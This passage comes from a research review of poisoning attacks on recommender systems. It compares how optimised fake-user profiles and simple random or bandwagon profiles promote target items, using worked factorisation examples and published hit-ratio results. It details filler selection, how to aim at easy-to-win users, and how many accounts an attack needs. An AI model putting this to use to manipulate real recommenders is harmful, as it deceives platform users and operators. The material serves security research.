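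| Fang and colleagues | Choice of fillers, for a smooth version of the hit ratio | Continuous ratings, 400 influential users, constant genuine users' vectors, one account at a time | Matrix factorisation; full data in the main version |
| Huang and colleagues | A poison model whose predictions determine the fillers | No derivative with respect to the fake data; an intuitive link between predictions and useful fillers | A neural recommender with known structure and data in the main version |
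| Tang and colleagues | Clicks of all fake users together, for a smooth ranking loss | Continuous clicks with a threshold; usually only the last training steps | Known click data; the surrogate may differ from the real recommender |

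## Why do optimised fake users move more recommendations?

In most promotion attacks, every fake user gives the target item the top rating. If an optimised attack beats a random one with the same number of accounts, the difference must therefore come mainly from the fillers, which are the other items the fake users rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by two numbers. Users with taste A have the vector (1, 0), users with taste B have (0, 1), and these vectors stay fixed. An A user's predicted score for an item is the first number in the item's vector, and a B user's is the second. An item needs a predicted score of at least 3.8 for a user to enter that user's recommendation list.

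The target has one genuine rating, a 2 from a B user. The recommender fits the target's vector $q$ by ridge regression, which is the training formula for matrix factorisation applied to a single item. With a penalty of 1, the solution is

$$q=\Big(I+\sum_u p_u p_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_u r_u\,p_u$$

where the sums run over everyone who rated the target. The single genuine rating gives $q$ = (0, 1), so A users have a predicted score of 0 and B users a score of 1.

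The attacker now adds four fake users who each rate the target 5. Random fillers mix the favourites of both groups, so suppose they place all four fake users at (0.5, 0.5). Then

$$q=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}10\\12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.6\\2.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Both scores are below 3.8, and nobody sees the target. If the attacker instead chooses fillers that A users like, and these place all four fake users at (1, 0), the result is

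$$q=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}20\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4.0\\1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

and every A user sees it.

The attack works better when the fake users point in the same direction as the A users. The difference in length between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) doesn't explain the result. Fake users at (0.71, 0.71) have the same length as those at (1, 0), but they give about (3.0, 2.5), which is worse for the attacker than the result at (0.5, 0.5). Shorter fake vectors have more effect here because the target's vector has to grow further to account for a rating of 5.

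| Position of the four fake users | Score for A users | Score for B users | Who sees the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.0 | Nobody |
| All at (0.5, 0.5) | 3.6 | 2.8 | Nobody |
| All at (0.71, 0.71) | 3.0 | 2.5 | Nobody |
| Two at (1, 0), two at (0, 1) | 3.3 | 3.0 | Nobody |
| All at (0, 1) | 0 | 3.7 | Nobody |
| All at (1, 0) | 4.0 | 1.0 | A users |

The example leaves out a lot. Real training also changes the users' vectors, and real tastes vary along many dimensions. Each person's list has its own score threshold, set by the items competing for a place, and the fillers change those items' scores too. Random fake users would also be scattered, so a few might end up near the A users by chance.

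The numbers in this example also favour the chosen fillers. A fifth fake user at (0.5, 0.5) would raise the A users' score to 3.9, so the random attack would reach all of them as well. Four fake users would be enough if the threshold were 3.5. The example shows how fillers can decide the outcome, but not how large the advantage usually is.

### Fillers decide whom a fake user can reach

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing the fillers alone. They dropped the rule that every fake user must rate the target and let each attack choose all its items by its own method. On MovieLens 100K with an attack size of 5%, or about 47 accounts, the random attack, the bandwagon attack and the PGA attack of Li and colleagues all left HR@10 within 0.0001 of its clean value of 0.0025. The attack by Huang and colleagues raised it to 0.0064, or about six people out of 943, compared with two or three before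 the attack.

This test doesn't fully isolate the fillers, because the optimised attack could still choose to rate the target. For each fake user, it picked the 31 items scored highest by a model trained to promote the target. A random fake user picks 31 of 1,682 films, so on average fewer than one of the 47 fake users would rate the target. Some of the optimised attack's lead may come from rating the target more often. Direct ratings clearly matter a lot. When every fake user had to rate the target, the optimised attack reached 0.0151 and the random attack 0.0078.

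Shams and Leith (2024), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, studied how a fake user's resemblance to genuine users raises predicted ratings. They grouped users with similar tastes into clusters and attacked one cluster at a time. Their fillers were items that the chosen cluster rated consistently, and higher than other clusters did. In tests on artificial users modelled on MovieLens and on the book site Goodreads, at least 90% of the fake users ended up in the intended cluster.

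They then updated the user and item vectors separately. When they held the item vectors fixed, the vectors of genuine users did not change, because each depends only on that user's ratings and the item vectors. When they held the user vectors fixed, the fake ratings pulled the target's vector towards the attacked cluster and its predicted rating rose. The target's vector also changed the most when training updated both sets of vectors in turn. This is the mechanism in the worked example. The effect also spread to other clusters, because they all share the target's vector and their tastes partly overlap.

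Shams and Leith used an attack without optimisation, in which the attacker needs to know the cluster's average rating for each item and picks fillers by a simple rule. They conclude that such an attack is enough to promote an item within a cluster, and cite earlier experiments in which more elaborate attacks did only slightly better than the average attack. Their main measure was the change in predicted rating, so their result is weaker evidence about recommendation lists. Still, it suggests that an attacker who already knows the audience can get much of the benefit of optimisation by choosing items by hand, as the segmented attack did with horror films. Optimisation should help most when the attacker doesn't know which audience to choose or which items its members have in common.

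Adding more fillers can weaken an attack, which suggests that they do more than make an account look active. Huang and colleagues promoted unpopular films on MovieLens 100K with 10 to 50 fillers per account. Their attack worked best with 20 and then got weaker. They suspect that long profiles include items that don't help the target or that compete with it for places on people's lists. On Last.fm, the effect first fell and then rose as they added fillers, so the best number depends on the data.

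### Some users are much cheaper to win than others

If the attacker in the worked example adds his fake users at (1, 0) one at a time, the A users' score rises from 0 to 2.5, 3.3, 3.75 and then 4.0. The first three accounts don't change any A user's recommendations. The fourth adds only 0.25 points, but that is enough to get the item recommended to every A user. Four accounts aimed at the B users would reach only 3.7, because the genuine rating of 2 lowers the score.

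The analysis by Shams and Leith gives a general formula for this. Suppose $m$ fake users all have the attacked cluster's vector $p_c$, the cluster's predicted rating of the target is $\hat r$, and the recommender updates only the target's vector. Written out in full, their result gives the new prediction as

$$\hat r'=\hat r+(r_{\max}-\hat r)\,\frac{ms}{1+ms},\qquad s=p_c^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ t}p_up_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}p_c$$

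where the sum covers only genuine users. The number $s$ measures how easily the target's vector moves in the cluster's direction. In the worked example it is 1 for the A users and 1/2 for the B users. Four fake users therefore close four fifths of the gap to a rating of 5 for A users but only two thirds for B users.

Genuine ratings of the target make $s$ smaller, but Shams and Leith prove that a growing number of them is certain to protect the target within a cluster only if they come from that cluster. In the worked example, another hundred ratings from B users would leave the A users' score after the attack at 4.0.

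They tested this with 100 fake users and four clusters of 250 artificial users based on MovieLens. The changes they report in the target's vector imply that the attacked cluster's predicted rating for the target rose by about 2.2 points when five of the cluster's members had rated it and by about 0.6 when all 250 had. When only the other three clusters had rated the target, the rise was about 2.7 points with five ratings from each cluster and 2.5 with 250 from each.

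This may help explain why unpopular items can be good targets. On MovieLens 100K, with an attack size of 5%, Huang and colleagues brought unpopular films to a higher hit ratio (0.0206) than randomly chosen ones (0.0151), although the unpopular films started at zero. Their explanation is that promoting an item also promotes similar items, which then compete with it, and an unpopular item has few similar ones. Both explanations could be true. On Last.fm, the unpopular targets gained more in relative terms but still ended with a lower hit ratio than the random ones.

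Li, Di and Chen (2022) argue in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* that earlier optimised attacks focused mostly on users whose recommendation lists the target item was unlikely to enter. They split MovieLens 100K users into three equal groups by how high the target's predicted score already was for each user. In Tang and colleagues' attack, the users with the lowest scores contributed the largest gradients, so they influenced the fake data most, but the target entered very few of their lists.

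The loss function partly explains why optimised fake users move more recommendations. Tang and colleagues convert each user's scores into shares that add up to 1, then weight each user by 1 minus the target's share. A user gets a weight of 0.7 if the target's share is 0.3, and 0.999 if it is 0.001. Users who already have the target on their lists still contribute.

Li, Di and Chen report a similar pattern for the attack of Fang and colleagues. This pattern is harder to explain from the loss alone, because with the attack's original settings the loss puts most of the weight on near misses. A user's gradient also depends on how strongly the fake data can change the predictions for that user.

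Their own attack, DADA (for "difficulty and diversity aware"), replaces the loss. For each user who does not yet have the target on their list, its difficulty term is

$$-\log(1-b\,\hat r_{u,t})$$

and it is zero for everyone else. With $b$ = 1, a user with a predicted score of 0.8 has four times the weight of a user with a score of 0.2. A second term, for diversity, favours users whose scores the attack has so far raised the least.

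The table shows HR@10, in per cent, on a matrix factorisation model with an attack size of 1%. Each target is a set of five items, as in the Gowalla test.

| Attack | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.01 | 1.95 |
| Random fillers | 9.07 | 1.96 |
| Popular fillers | 9.12 | 1.96 |
| Tang and colleagues | 10.17 | 2.27 |
| DADA, diversity term only | 10.78 | 2.36 |
| DADA, difficulty term only | 11.45 | 2.53 |
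| DADA, both terms | 12.20 | 2.86 |

DADA computes its gradients the same way as Tang and colleagues' attack, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of the loss. On MovieLens 100K, adding the difficulty term alone roughly doubled the gain over the clean system, from 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the attack had been optimising partly for users whose recommendations it could not change.

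A high starting score is only a rough sign that a user is easy to win. In the worked example, B users start at 1 and A users at 0, so B users are closer to the threshold, yet four fake users can win the A users and not the B users. An attacker also needs to know how much each added fake user raises a user's score.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, directly estimate how each person's recommendations respond to fake users. They criticise DADA for favouring easy users without measuring how difficult each user is. Their method attacks a surrogate model with one fake user per person in the intended audience, then two, and so on, repeating each simulation about ten times. They use the results to estimate each person's chance of seeing the target item at each number of fake users. Dynamic programming then divides the fake users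 among the audience to maximise the sum of these chances. Adding this step improved three existing attacks in tests on three datasets.

When the attacker has no reliable surrogate, Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure. They count the three-step paths from a user to the target. Each path goes from the user to an item they chose, then to another user who chose it, then to the target. In the ratings table near the start, Ana has six such paths to film T, three through Ben and three through Carla. A fake user who rates A, C, E and T adds three more, while one who rates D, F and T adds none, because Ana hasn't rated D or F.

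This count has a rank correlation of 0.9998 with a factorisation model's predicted scores. The reported p-value is consistent with only about fifty data points, so the correlation was probably calculated from averages over groups of user-item pairs, not from individual pairs. Even so, it shows why shared fillers matter on a site that records only clicks.

*IndirectAD* (2025) deals with users who are hard to win over in another way, by promoting the target through an intermediate item that already suits their tastes.

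### Fake users should complement one another

In the worked example, four fake users at (1, 0) put the target on the A users' lists, so a fifth there adds nothing. Five at (0, 1) would do the same for the B users. Together these nine accounts reach everyone, whereas nine at (1, 0) reach only half the users if the two groups are equal in size. Fake users at (0.5, 0.5) could also reach everyone, but it would take 38 of them.

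With only four accounts, however, splitting them evenly between two groups wins over no users. An attacker with few accounts should concentrate them on one group. Varying the accounts starts to help when the attacker has more than the easiest group requires.

Li, Di and Chen found that existing attacks tend to concentrate their fake users too narrowly. They ran the attack of Tang and colleagues on MovieLens 100K with an attack size of 5% and sorted the genuine users into three clusters. Nearly all the effect fell on the cluster that contained most of the fake users, while hit ratios in the other two hardly changed. Users with similar tastes produce gradients that point in similar directions, so a large cluster can dominate the sum of the gradients. When Li, Di and Chen added the diversity term to the same attack, hit ratios rose in the other two clusters and rose further in the first.

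In the table above, the diversity term alone helped less than the difficulty term alone, but the two together worked better than either. This makes sense if the attacker needs to reach several groups and choose people within each group whom he can win over. The attack size in that table is only 1%, or about nine accounts on MovieLens 100K, so diversity can help even a small attack.

Too much variety can make the attack less effective. In the attack of Huang and colleagues on MovieLens 100K, the factor $\delta$ worked best at 0.9, where the most common filler appeared in 13 of about 47 accounts. Lower values gave more variety but made the attack weaker, presumably because the method had to use less suitable items. At some settings the attack no longer beat all the simpler ones.

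### The objective should match the result being measured

If the two groups in the worked example are equal in size, the four fake users at (0.5, 0.5) raise the average predicted score by 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the four at (1, 0). An attacker who maximised the average prediction would therefore choose the first attack, even though it doesn't put the target on any user's list.

The 2016 attacks of Li and colleagues maximise predicted ratings, while the attack of Fang and colleagues targets the recommendation lists. Li, Di and Chen compared them on MovieLens 100K under the same conditions as the table above. Both of the 2016 attacks raised HR@10 from 9.01% to 9.23%, and the attack of Fang and colleagues raised it to 9.74%. The difference in objective could explain that gap, but the attacks also differ in how they choose their fillers. The attack of Tang and colleagues reached 10.17%,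 and Li, Di and Chen blame rough gradients for the weaker results of the other three. The comparison between DADA and the attack of Tang and colleagues is better evidence that the objective matters, because both use the same kind of gradient.

An objective can also match the attacker's surrogate too closely. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tests the attack of Tang and colleagues on MovieLens 1M, with a factorisation model as the surrogate. The fake users raised HR@10 by 32% on a recommender of the same type but by only 16% to 22% on three other types. Part of the attack's effect therefore depended on details of the surrogate that the other recommenders did not share.

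The worked example has the same weakness. The chosen fake users bring the A users' score to 4.0, just above the threshold of 3.8. If the recommender used a penalty of 1.5 instead of the 1 the attacker assumed, the score would be 3.6, and with the same threshold the attack would reach nobody. An attacker who is unsure of the model can aim well above the threshold, as Huang and colleagues do with the margin $\kappa$, but then needs more fake accounts for each person the attack reaches.

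## How large is the advantage in experiments?

In white-box tests, optimised fake users have reached from about 5% more people than the best competing attack to about eight times as many. Some optimised attacks have done worse than random ones. The founding experiments date from 2016 to 2021. Few later comparisons include simple attacks, and the results of the broadest one are much less favourable to optimisation.

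### Simple and optimised attacks on the same model

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They attacked neural matrix factorisation with the random attack, a bandwagon attack, the PGA attack of Li and colleagues, and their own method. They chose one set of target items from the whole catalogue and another from only its unpopular items, with ten targets per set on MovieLens 100K and Last.fm and five on MovieLens 1M. Every fake user rated the target and 30 filler items. They trained the recommender 30 times on the poisoned data and averaged the results.

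The table shows HR@10, in per cent, at an attack size of 5%, which is about 47 accounts on MovieLens 100K, 35 on Last.fm and 302 on MovieLens 1M. The last column is the result of Huang and colleagues' attack divided by the best result among the other three attacks.

| Data | Targets from | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | PGA | Huang and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | All items | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.51 | 1.7 |
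| MovieLens 100K | Unpopular items | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 2.06 | 6.2 |
| Last.fm | All items | 0.24 | 2.16 | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 1.1 |
| Last.fm | Unpopular items | 0.03 | 1.18 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.61 | 1.4 |
| MovieLens 1M | All items | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| MovieLens 1M | Unpopular items | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.8 |

Their attack came first in every row, and at the three smaller attack sizes they tried on the two smaller datasets. Its largest lead was on unpopular MovieLens 100K films at an attack size of 3%, where it reached about eight times as many people as PGA, the next best attack. They did not test the average attack, which is identical to the random attack on implicit data like these.

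The optimised attack's lead was larger for unpopular targets on all three datasets. Huang and colleagues attribute gains on such targets to weaker competition from similar items, but this can't fully explain the larger lead, because the simple attacks would benefit too. On MovieLens 100K, the random attack gained only half as much for unpopular films as for films from the whole catalogue, while the optimised attack gained more for the unpopular films. A more likely reason is that an item with almost no genuine ratings gets its vector almost entirely from the fake users, so it matters more which fillers they rate.

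The definition of "unpopular" also differs between the datasets. It means fewer than six ratings on MovieLens 100K and fewer than twelve on Last.fm, where the unpopular artists all had ten or eleven because Huang and colleagues had already removed those with fewer than ten. The sixfold lead therefore comes from the most obscure items in the study.

### Large multiples and small audiences

Huang and colleagues report that their attack got unpopular Last.fm artists recommended to about 53 times as many people as before, compared with 39 times for the random attack. Both multiples are large because the starting value was only 0.03% of 701 users, or about a fifth of a person when averaged over targets and trainings. The optimised attack reached about 11 people and the random attack about 8. Rounding in the 0.03% figure alone means the optimised attack's multiple could be anywhere from 46 to 64.

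A better baseline is the hit ratio of an average item. If every user gets a list of ten and the catalogue has 1,682 films, the average film appears on 10/1,682 of the lists, or 0.59%. On MovieLens 100K, the random attack raised the hit ratio of unpopular films from zero to less than half that level, while the optimised attack raised it to three and a half times that level. This is a real difference in exposure, although the optimised attack put a film on the lists of about 19 of the 943 users, compared with two or three for the random attack.

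Both kinds of attack seem to reach few extra people per fake account on MovieLens 1M. The 302 optimised accounts put a film chosen from the whole catalogue on about 60 people's recommendation lists, up from 10 before the attack. That is one extra person for every six accounts, compared with one for every eight in the bandwagon attack.

When the target is already well known, the ratio of hit ratios can hide a large advantage. In the test by Li, Di and Chen on MovieLens 100K, the hit ratio was already 9.01% without an attack. The hit ratio under DADA was only 1.3 times that under popular fillers, but DADA raised it about 29 times as much.

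The length of the recommendation list also matters. Huang and colleagues varied it from 5 to 20 items, using unpopular targets and an attack size of 1%. On MovieLens 100K, their attack kept a lead of roughly five to six times at every length. On Last.fm, it reached only a sixth more people than the best competitor with lists of 5, and about half more with lists of 10 or more. An HR@10 from one paper is therefore not comparable with an HR@50 from another, even on the same data.

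### How much of the lead could be noise

Results varied widely between targets. For the ten Last.fm targets from the whole catalogue, the standard deviation was 1.09 percentage points under the optimised attack and 0.98 under the random attack. The two averages differ by only 0.27 points, or about 0.6 standard errors if the two sets of results were independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. An artist-by-artist comparison might be more sensitive, but the published figures don't allow one. By the same rough test, the sixfold lead on unpopular MovieLens 100K films is about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

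Training the recommender 30 times averages out the randomness in its training, but not necessarily the randomness in which filler items the random attack drew.

The PGA results also give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. PGA optimises only the ratings of its fillers, and Huang and colleagues converted every rating to 1 before training. If their version of PGA drew its fillers at random, as the original does, it was practically the same as the random attack in this test, so any difference between the two is mostly chance. Their hit ratios differ by about a third on unpopular MovieLens 100K films and by 15% on MovieLens 1M films from the whole catalogue. The optimised attack's lead of one eighth on Last.fm artists from the whole catalogue is smaller than both of these differences.

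This would also explain why PGA did little better than the random attack. Across all 18 combinations of data, targets and attack size, it won 11 times, lost 6 and tied once. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, since PGA assumes a plain factorisation and their recommender includes a neural network. Either way, an attacker who used PGA here would have gained almost nothing from the optimisation.

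The optimised attack also did worse than simple ones when the attacker did not know how many layers the neural network had. With targets from the whole Last.fm catalogue and an attack size of 0.5%, it reached 0.15% of users, while the random attack reached 0.20%. At 1% it came last of the four attacks, although all four were within 0.06 percentage points of one another. At 3% and 5% it was ahead again.

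### Weak baselines

An optimised attack can look good because the attacks it is compared with are weak. The bandwagon attack in this comparison took a tenth of its fillers from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and the rest from the remaining items. An account with 30 fillers would therefore have three popular ones, which is the average for a purely random choice. Even if the other 27 could also include popular items, the average would rise only to about six.

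On MovieLens, Huang and colleagues also defined popularity as a high average rating, so a film with a single five-star rating counts as popular. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), an earlier paper from Fang's group, used a similar rule, but only one of each account's ten fillers was chosen for its high average rating.

In the early experiments, by contrast, the bandwagon attack's best-sellers made every fake account overlap with a large share of genuine users. The random and bandwagon attacks in the table scored similarly mostly because they were nearly identical, so their scores don't show that popular fillers are useless.

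### The 150-fold rise on Yelp

Fang and colleagues report a much larger effect on ordinary matrix factorisation with star ratings. They added 58 fake users to Yelp data with 11,534 genuine ones, an attack size of 0.5%. The HR@10 of a randomly chosen target item rose about 150-fold, from 0.15% to 22.62%. The number of genuine users with the target in their top ten recommendations therefore rose from about 17 to about 2,600.

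It is harder to say how much of this came from the optimisation, because Fang and colleagues tested neither the random nor the average attack. They describe both as unsatisfactory in earlier work. The average attack would have been an especially useful control, since it differs from theirs only in which filler items the accounts rate. The nearest substitute is PGA, which uses random fillers. PGA's computed ratings do affect the recommender here, because the model learns from star ratings.

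The table shows HR@10, in per cent, averaged over ten targets. The second dataset contains ratings of digital music on Amazon by 8,844 users.

| Attack | Yelp, 0.5% | Yelp, 5% | Amazon music, 0.5% | Amazon music, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| PGA | 16.23 | 64.42 | 9.45 | 57.02 |
| SGLD | 17.57 | 64.31 | 10.21 | 57.31 |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 random users | 16.47 | 65.32 | 9.42 | 56.53 |
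| Fang and colleagues, all users | 23.04 | 68.06 | 13.55 | 58.32 |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 influential users | 22.62 | 68.13 | 15.21 | 60.21 |

PGA alone produced a 108-fold rise on Yelp. Most of the 150-fold rise therefore came from having 58 accounts give the target the top rating, and choosing the fillers by optimisation increased the number of people reached by about 40%. At an attack size of 5%, optimisation added only about 6%. Fang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between targets or training runs, so it is unclear whether a gain that small is real.

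The attack lost its advantage when Fang and colleagues computed the fillers to reach 400 randomly chosen users instead of the influential ones. It then did about as well as PGA on both datasets, although it still used the same gradients and the same smooth version of the hit ratio. A variant that kept all users but weighted each by influence reached 23.12% on Yelp at 0.5%, slightly more than any version in the table.

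The absolute numbers are far higher than those of Huang and colleagues. On Yelp, each of the 58 fake accounts gained about 45 people, while on MovieLens 1M it took six accounts to gain one. This is probably partly because items in the Yelp dataset have fewer ratings. The average business has 20, so 58 fake ratings outnumber the genuine ones almost three to one, while the average film in MovieLens 1M has 270. The kind of feedback probably matters too. A model that learns from star ratings can predict a high rating for an item that few people have rated, as long as they all gave it a 5, whereas a model that learns from clicks tends to prefer items with many clicks, and a few dozen fake clicks don't bring an obscure film close to the best-known titles.

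### Damage to overall accuracy

Attacks that aim to make everyone's recommendations worse need measures other than hit ratios. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists separate measures for them, including the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings.

Li and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this goal in 2016, and both PGA and SGLD did more damage than uniformly random profiles. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as raising the root-mean-square error, a similar measure that gives more weight to large errors. This is evidence that optimisation helps an attacker who wants to degrade the system, but it is only weak evidence about promotion. PGA was computed for a different goal in that experiment, and in later promotion experiments it had mixed results against the random attack.

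Promotion attacks seem to do little harm to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured recall@20, the share of a user's held-back test items that appear in their top 20 recommendations. On an undefended factorisation model trained on Gowalla, recall was 11.35% without an attack, 11.31% under the random attack and 11.24% under the bandwagon attack. The optimised attacks of Huang and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues lowered it to about 10.7%, but on Yelp data both left recall slightly higher than it was without an attack.

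A second measure, NDCG@20, gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. On Gowalla, it rose from 7.2% to 8.2% under both optimised attacks, while recall fell. The rise seems more likely to come from a difference in how the models were trained than from the attacks, since fake users promoting five obscure venues are unlikely to improve the ranking of everything else by that much. Such a difference could also account for the fall in recall.

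### Later comparisons

Results are hard to compare across papers because researchers prepare the same data in different ways. For example, Tang and colleagues used a version of the Gowalla dataset with about 13,100 users, while Zhang and colleagues used one with 29,858. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) complain in *RecAD* that inconsistent data processing and attack settings lead to unfair comparisons, and that many papers come without public code. They built a shared software library to run attacks and defences under the same conditions. It lists a third version of Gowalla, with 107,092 users.

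In their review of earlier work, Wang, Ye and colleagues also write that all attacks using neural networks outperform gradient-based and simple attacks on real data. The results Zhang and colleagues published a year later don't support such a broad claim.

Zhang and colleagues were studying a defence, but they also ran two simple and two optimised attacks on undefended models. Each attack promoted five unpopular items, using one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. The attacker did not know the recommender's structure or parameters, so the attacks were not white-box. The table shows HR@50, in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs. Without an attack, every value was 0.000. MIND is a set of news-reading records, and LightGCN is a recommender that computes its vectors from the network of links between users and items.

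| Model and data | Random | Bandwagon | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.148 ± 0.030 | 0.120 ± 0.027 | 0.201 ± 0.020 | 0.246 ± 0.097 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 0.035 ± 0.007 | 0.073 ± 0.032 | 0.223 ± 0.040 | 0.153 ± 0.025 |
| Matrix factorisation, MIND | 0.032 ± 0.007 | 0.169 ± 0.017 | 0.023 ± 0.013 | Out of memory |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.234 ± 0.116 | 0.639 ± 0.090 | 0.231 ± 0.048 | 0.718 ± 0.134 |
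| Neural matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.404 ± 0.196 | 0.887 ± 0.260 | 0.047 ± 0.017 | 0.210 ± 0.077 |

Optimisation clearly helped on the Yelp data, where Huang and colleagues' attack reached three times as many people as the bandwagon attack. On Gowalla with matrix factorisation, both optimised attacks had higher averages than the simple ones, although the results of Tang and colleagues' attack varied a lot between runs. With LightGCN, the lead of Tang and colleagues' attack over the bandwagon attack was small enough to be due to chance.

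The most surprising result, in the last row, is that Huang and colleagues' attack did worse than every other attack on neural matrix factorisation, the model it was designed for. It put each target on about 14 people's lists, compared with about 120 for the random attack and 265 for the bandwagon attack. Tang and colleagues' attack also did worse than both of these simple attacks. The differences from the bandwagon attack are much too large to be noise between runs.

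This may be partly because the attacker doesn't know the model. The settings may also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues took them from the original papers instead of tuning them for each dataset. Huang and colleagues used a different $\delta$, the factor that varies the fillers, for each of their datasets, so the test may understate what their attack can do. But an attacker who can't see the results of his attack can't easily retune it either.

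Zhang and colleagues chose highly popular items as the bandwagon attack's fillers. On every model except the factorisation model trained on Gowalla, it reached at least twice as many people as the random attack. This makes it a much harder baseline than the version Huang and colleagues used. An optimised attack that beats one with random fillers may still lose to one that simply uses the most popular items.

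The simple attacks also took far less time to prepare. Zhang and colleagues generated them in seconds, while the optimised attacks took hours on a data-centre graphics processor for Gowalla and Yelp. On MIND, Huang and colleagues' attack ran for several days and reached about 33 people per target, compared with about 240 for the bandwagon attack.

The most recent result again favours optimisation, at a much smaller attack size of 0.1%. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports an HR@20 of 1.14% on Amazon book data with a factorisation model for clicks, while the closest competing method that also adds fake profiles scored zero. The advantage therefore can't be expressed as a multiple, and it reflects *IndirectAD*'s use of an intermediate item as well as its computation of the fake users' data.

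## Does the advantage hold for other kinds of recommender?

Most of the results so far come from matrix factorisation and related neural models. Other recommenders calculate their lists differently from the same ratings or clicks, so an attacker has to solve a different optimisation problem for each. Optimised fake users outperform simple attacks in most published comparisons, but the advantage ranges from nothing to more than tenfold. On federated recommenders, much of the advantage comes from the attacker's access to the system rather than from optimisation.

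### Neighbourhood methods

A user-based neighbourhood method recommends what a person's most similar users rated highly. A fake user can promote the target to Ana only if it is among her K nearest neighbours and lifts the target's score above that of something on her list. Chen and colleagues turn these two conditions into the two terms of a loss. For each genuine user $u$ who has not rated the target $t$, their attack, UNAttack, adds

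$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{v\in S_u}\sigma(s_{uv}-s_{uf})+\lambda\sum_{i\in L_u}\sigma(\hat r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,t})$$

Here $S_u$ contains the user's current neighbours, $L_u$ is the recommendation list, $s_{uf}$ is the similarity between $u$ and the fake user $f$, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is a smooth step function. The first sum falls as the fake user becomes more similar to $u$ than the current neighbours are. The second sum falls as the target overtakes the items on the list.

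A neighbourhood method has no parameters to train, so the attacker can differentiate the similarity formula directly. Generating the fake users for a 2% attack took 9 to 28 minutes, depending on the dataset.

As in Fang and colleagues' attack on factorisation, the computation determines only which fillers an account rates, and the ratings follow the average attack's rule. Chen and colleagues also ran the average attack, so comparing the two almost isolates the effect of the choice of fillers. The table shows HR@20, in per cent, at an attack size of 1%, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. "Co-rated" is a rule that favours fillers people often rated alongside the target.

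| Data | No attack | Random | Average | Co-rated | UNAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 8.81 |
| MovieLens 100K | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| Amazon video | 0.36 | 1.84 | 2.30 | 4.37 | 13.04 |

The random and average attacks changed nothing on MovieLens, even at 2%, although Lam and Riedl's average attack had worked very well on a user-based method. The similarity measure probably explains this. Chen and colleagues used cosine similarity over the whole catalogue, counting unrated films as zero, so similarity depends heavily on how many films two people have both rated. An account with 106 random fillers shares about seven films with a genuine user who has rated 106. Genuine users share many more because they watch the same popular films, so accounts with random fillers rarely get into anyone's 30 nearest neighbours. Lam and Riedl's fake users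 rated every film, so they shared every film a genuine user had rated.

By the same reasoning, accounts filled with the most-rated films should do much better than random ones. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Their bandwagon attack took a fifth of its fillers from films with high average ratings rather than many ratings, and did no better than the random attack on FilmTrust or MovieLens. UNAttack's tenfold lead on FilmTrust is therefore over weak simple attacks. The better co-rated rule raised the hit ratio to 4.69% at an attack size of 2% on MovieLens, a gain about half as large as UNAttack's.

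The choice of similarity measure also affects how vulnerable the recommender is. All the attacks did worse against a version that used Euclidean distance than against versions that used cosine or Pearson similarity. Chen and colleagues explain that it is easy to make a fake user's vector point in the same direction as a genuine user's, but harder to make the two vectors close. They do not report how well the Euclidean version recommends.

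### Random walks on a graph

Some recommenders treat the ratings as a network in which each rating links a user to an item. To make recommendations for Ana, the system simulates a walk that starts at her node and moves along the links, favouring high ratings. At each step, it returns to her with probability $\alpha$. The share of time the walk spends at each node solves

$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u+\alpha\,e_u$$

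where $Q$ contains the probabilities of stepping from one node to another and $e_u$ is 1 at Ana's node and 0 elsewhere. The system recommends the items with the largest values in $p_u$ that she has not rated.

A walk can reach the fake user through the filler items and then go on to the target. In the ratings table near the start of this report, a walk from Ana reaches film T in three steps with probability 3.9%, ignoring returns. If the attacker adds the average attack's fake user, who rates A 4, C 2, E 3 and T 5, the probability rises to 8.4%.

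A good filler is an item the walk visits often, but without so many ratings that the walk usually leaves by another link. In the example, the walk moves to the fake user with probability 4/24 from A and 3/12 from E, which has fewer ratings. Additional fillers create more routes to the fake user, but they also receive a larger share of the steps leaving it. With these three fillers, only 5/14 of those steps lead to T.

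*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, by Fang, Yang, Gong and Liu, makes this choice by gradient descent. The attack uses the same smooth step function as the group's later attack on factorisation, but compares the values in $p_u$ instead of predicted ratings. If $w$ stands for the fake user's ratings, differentiating the walk equation gives

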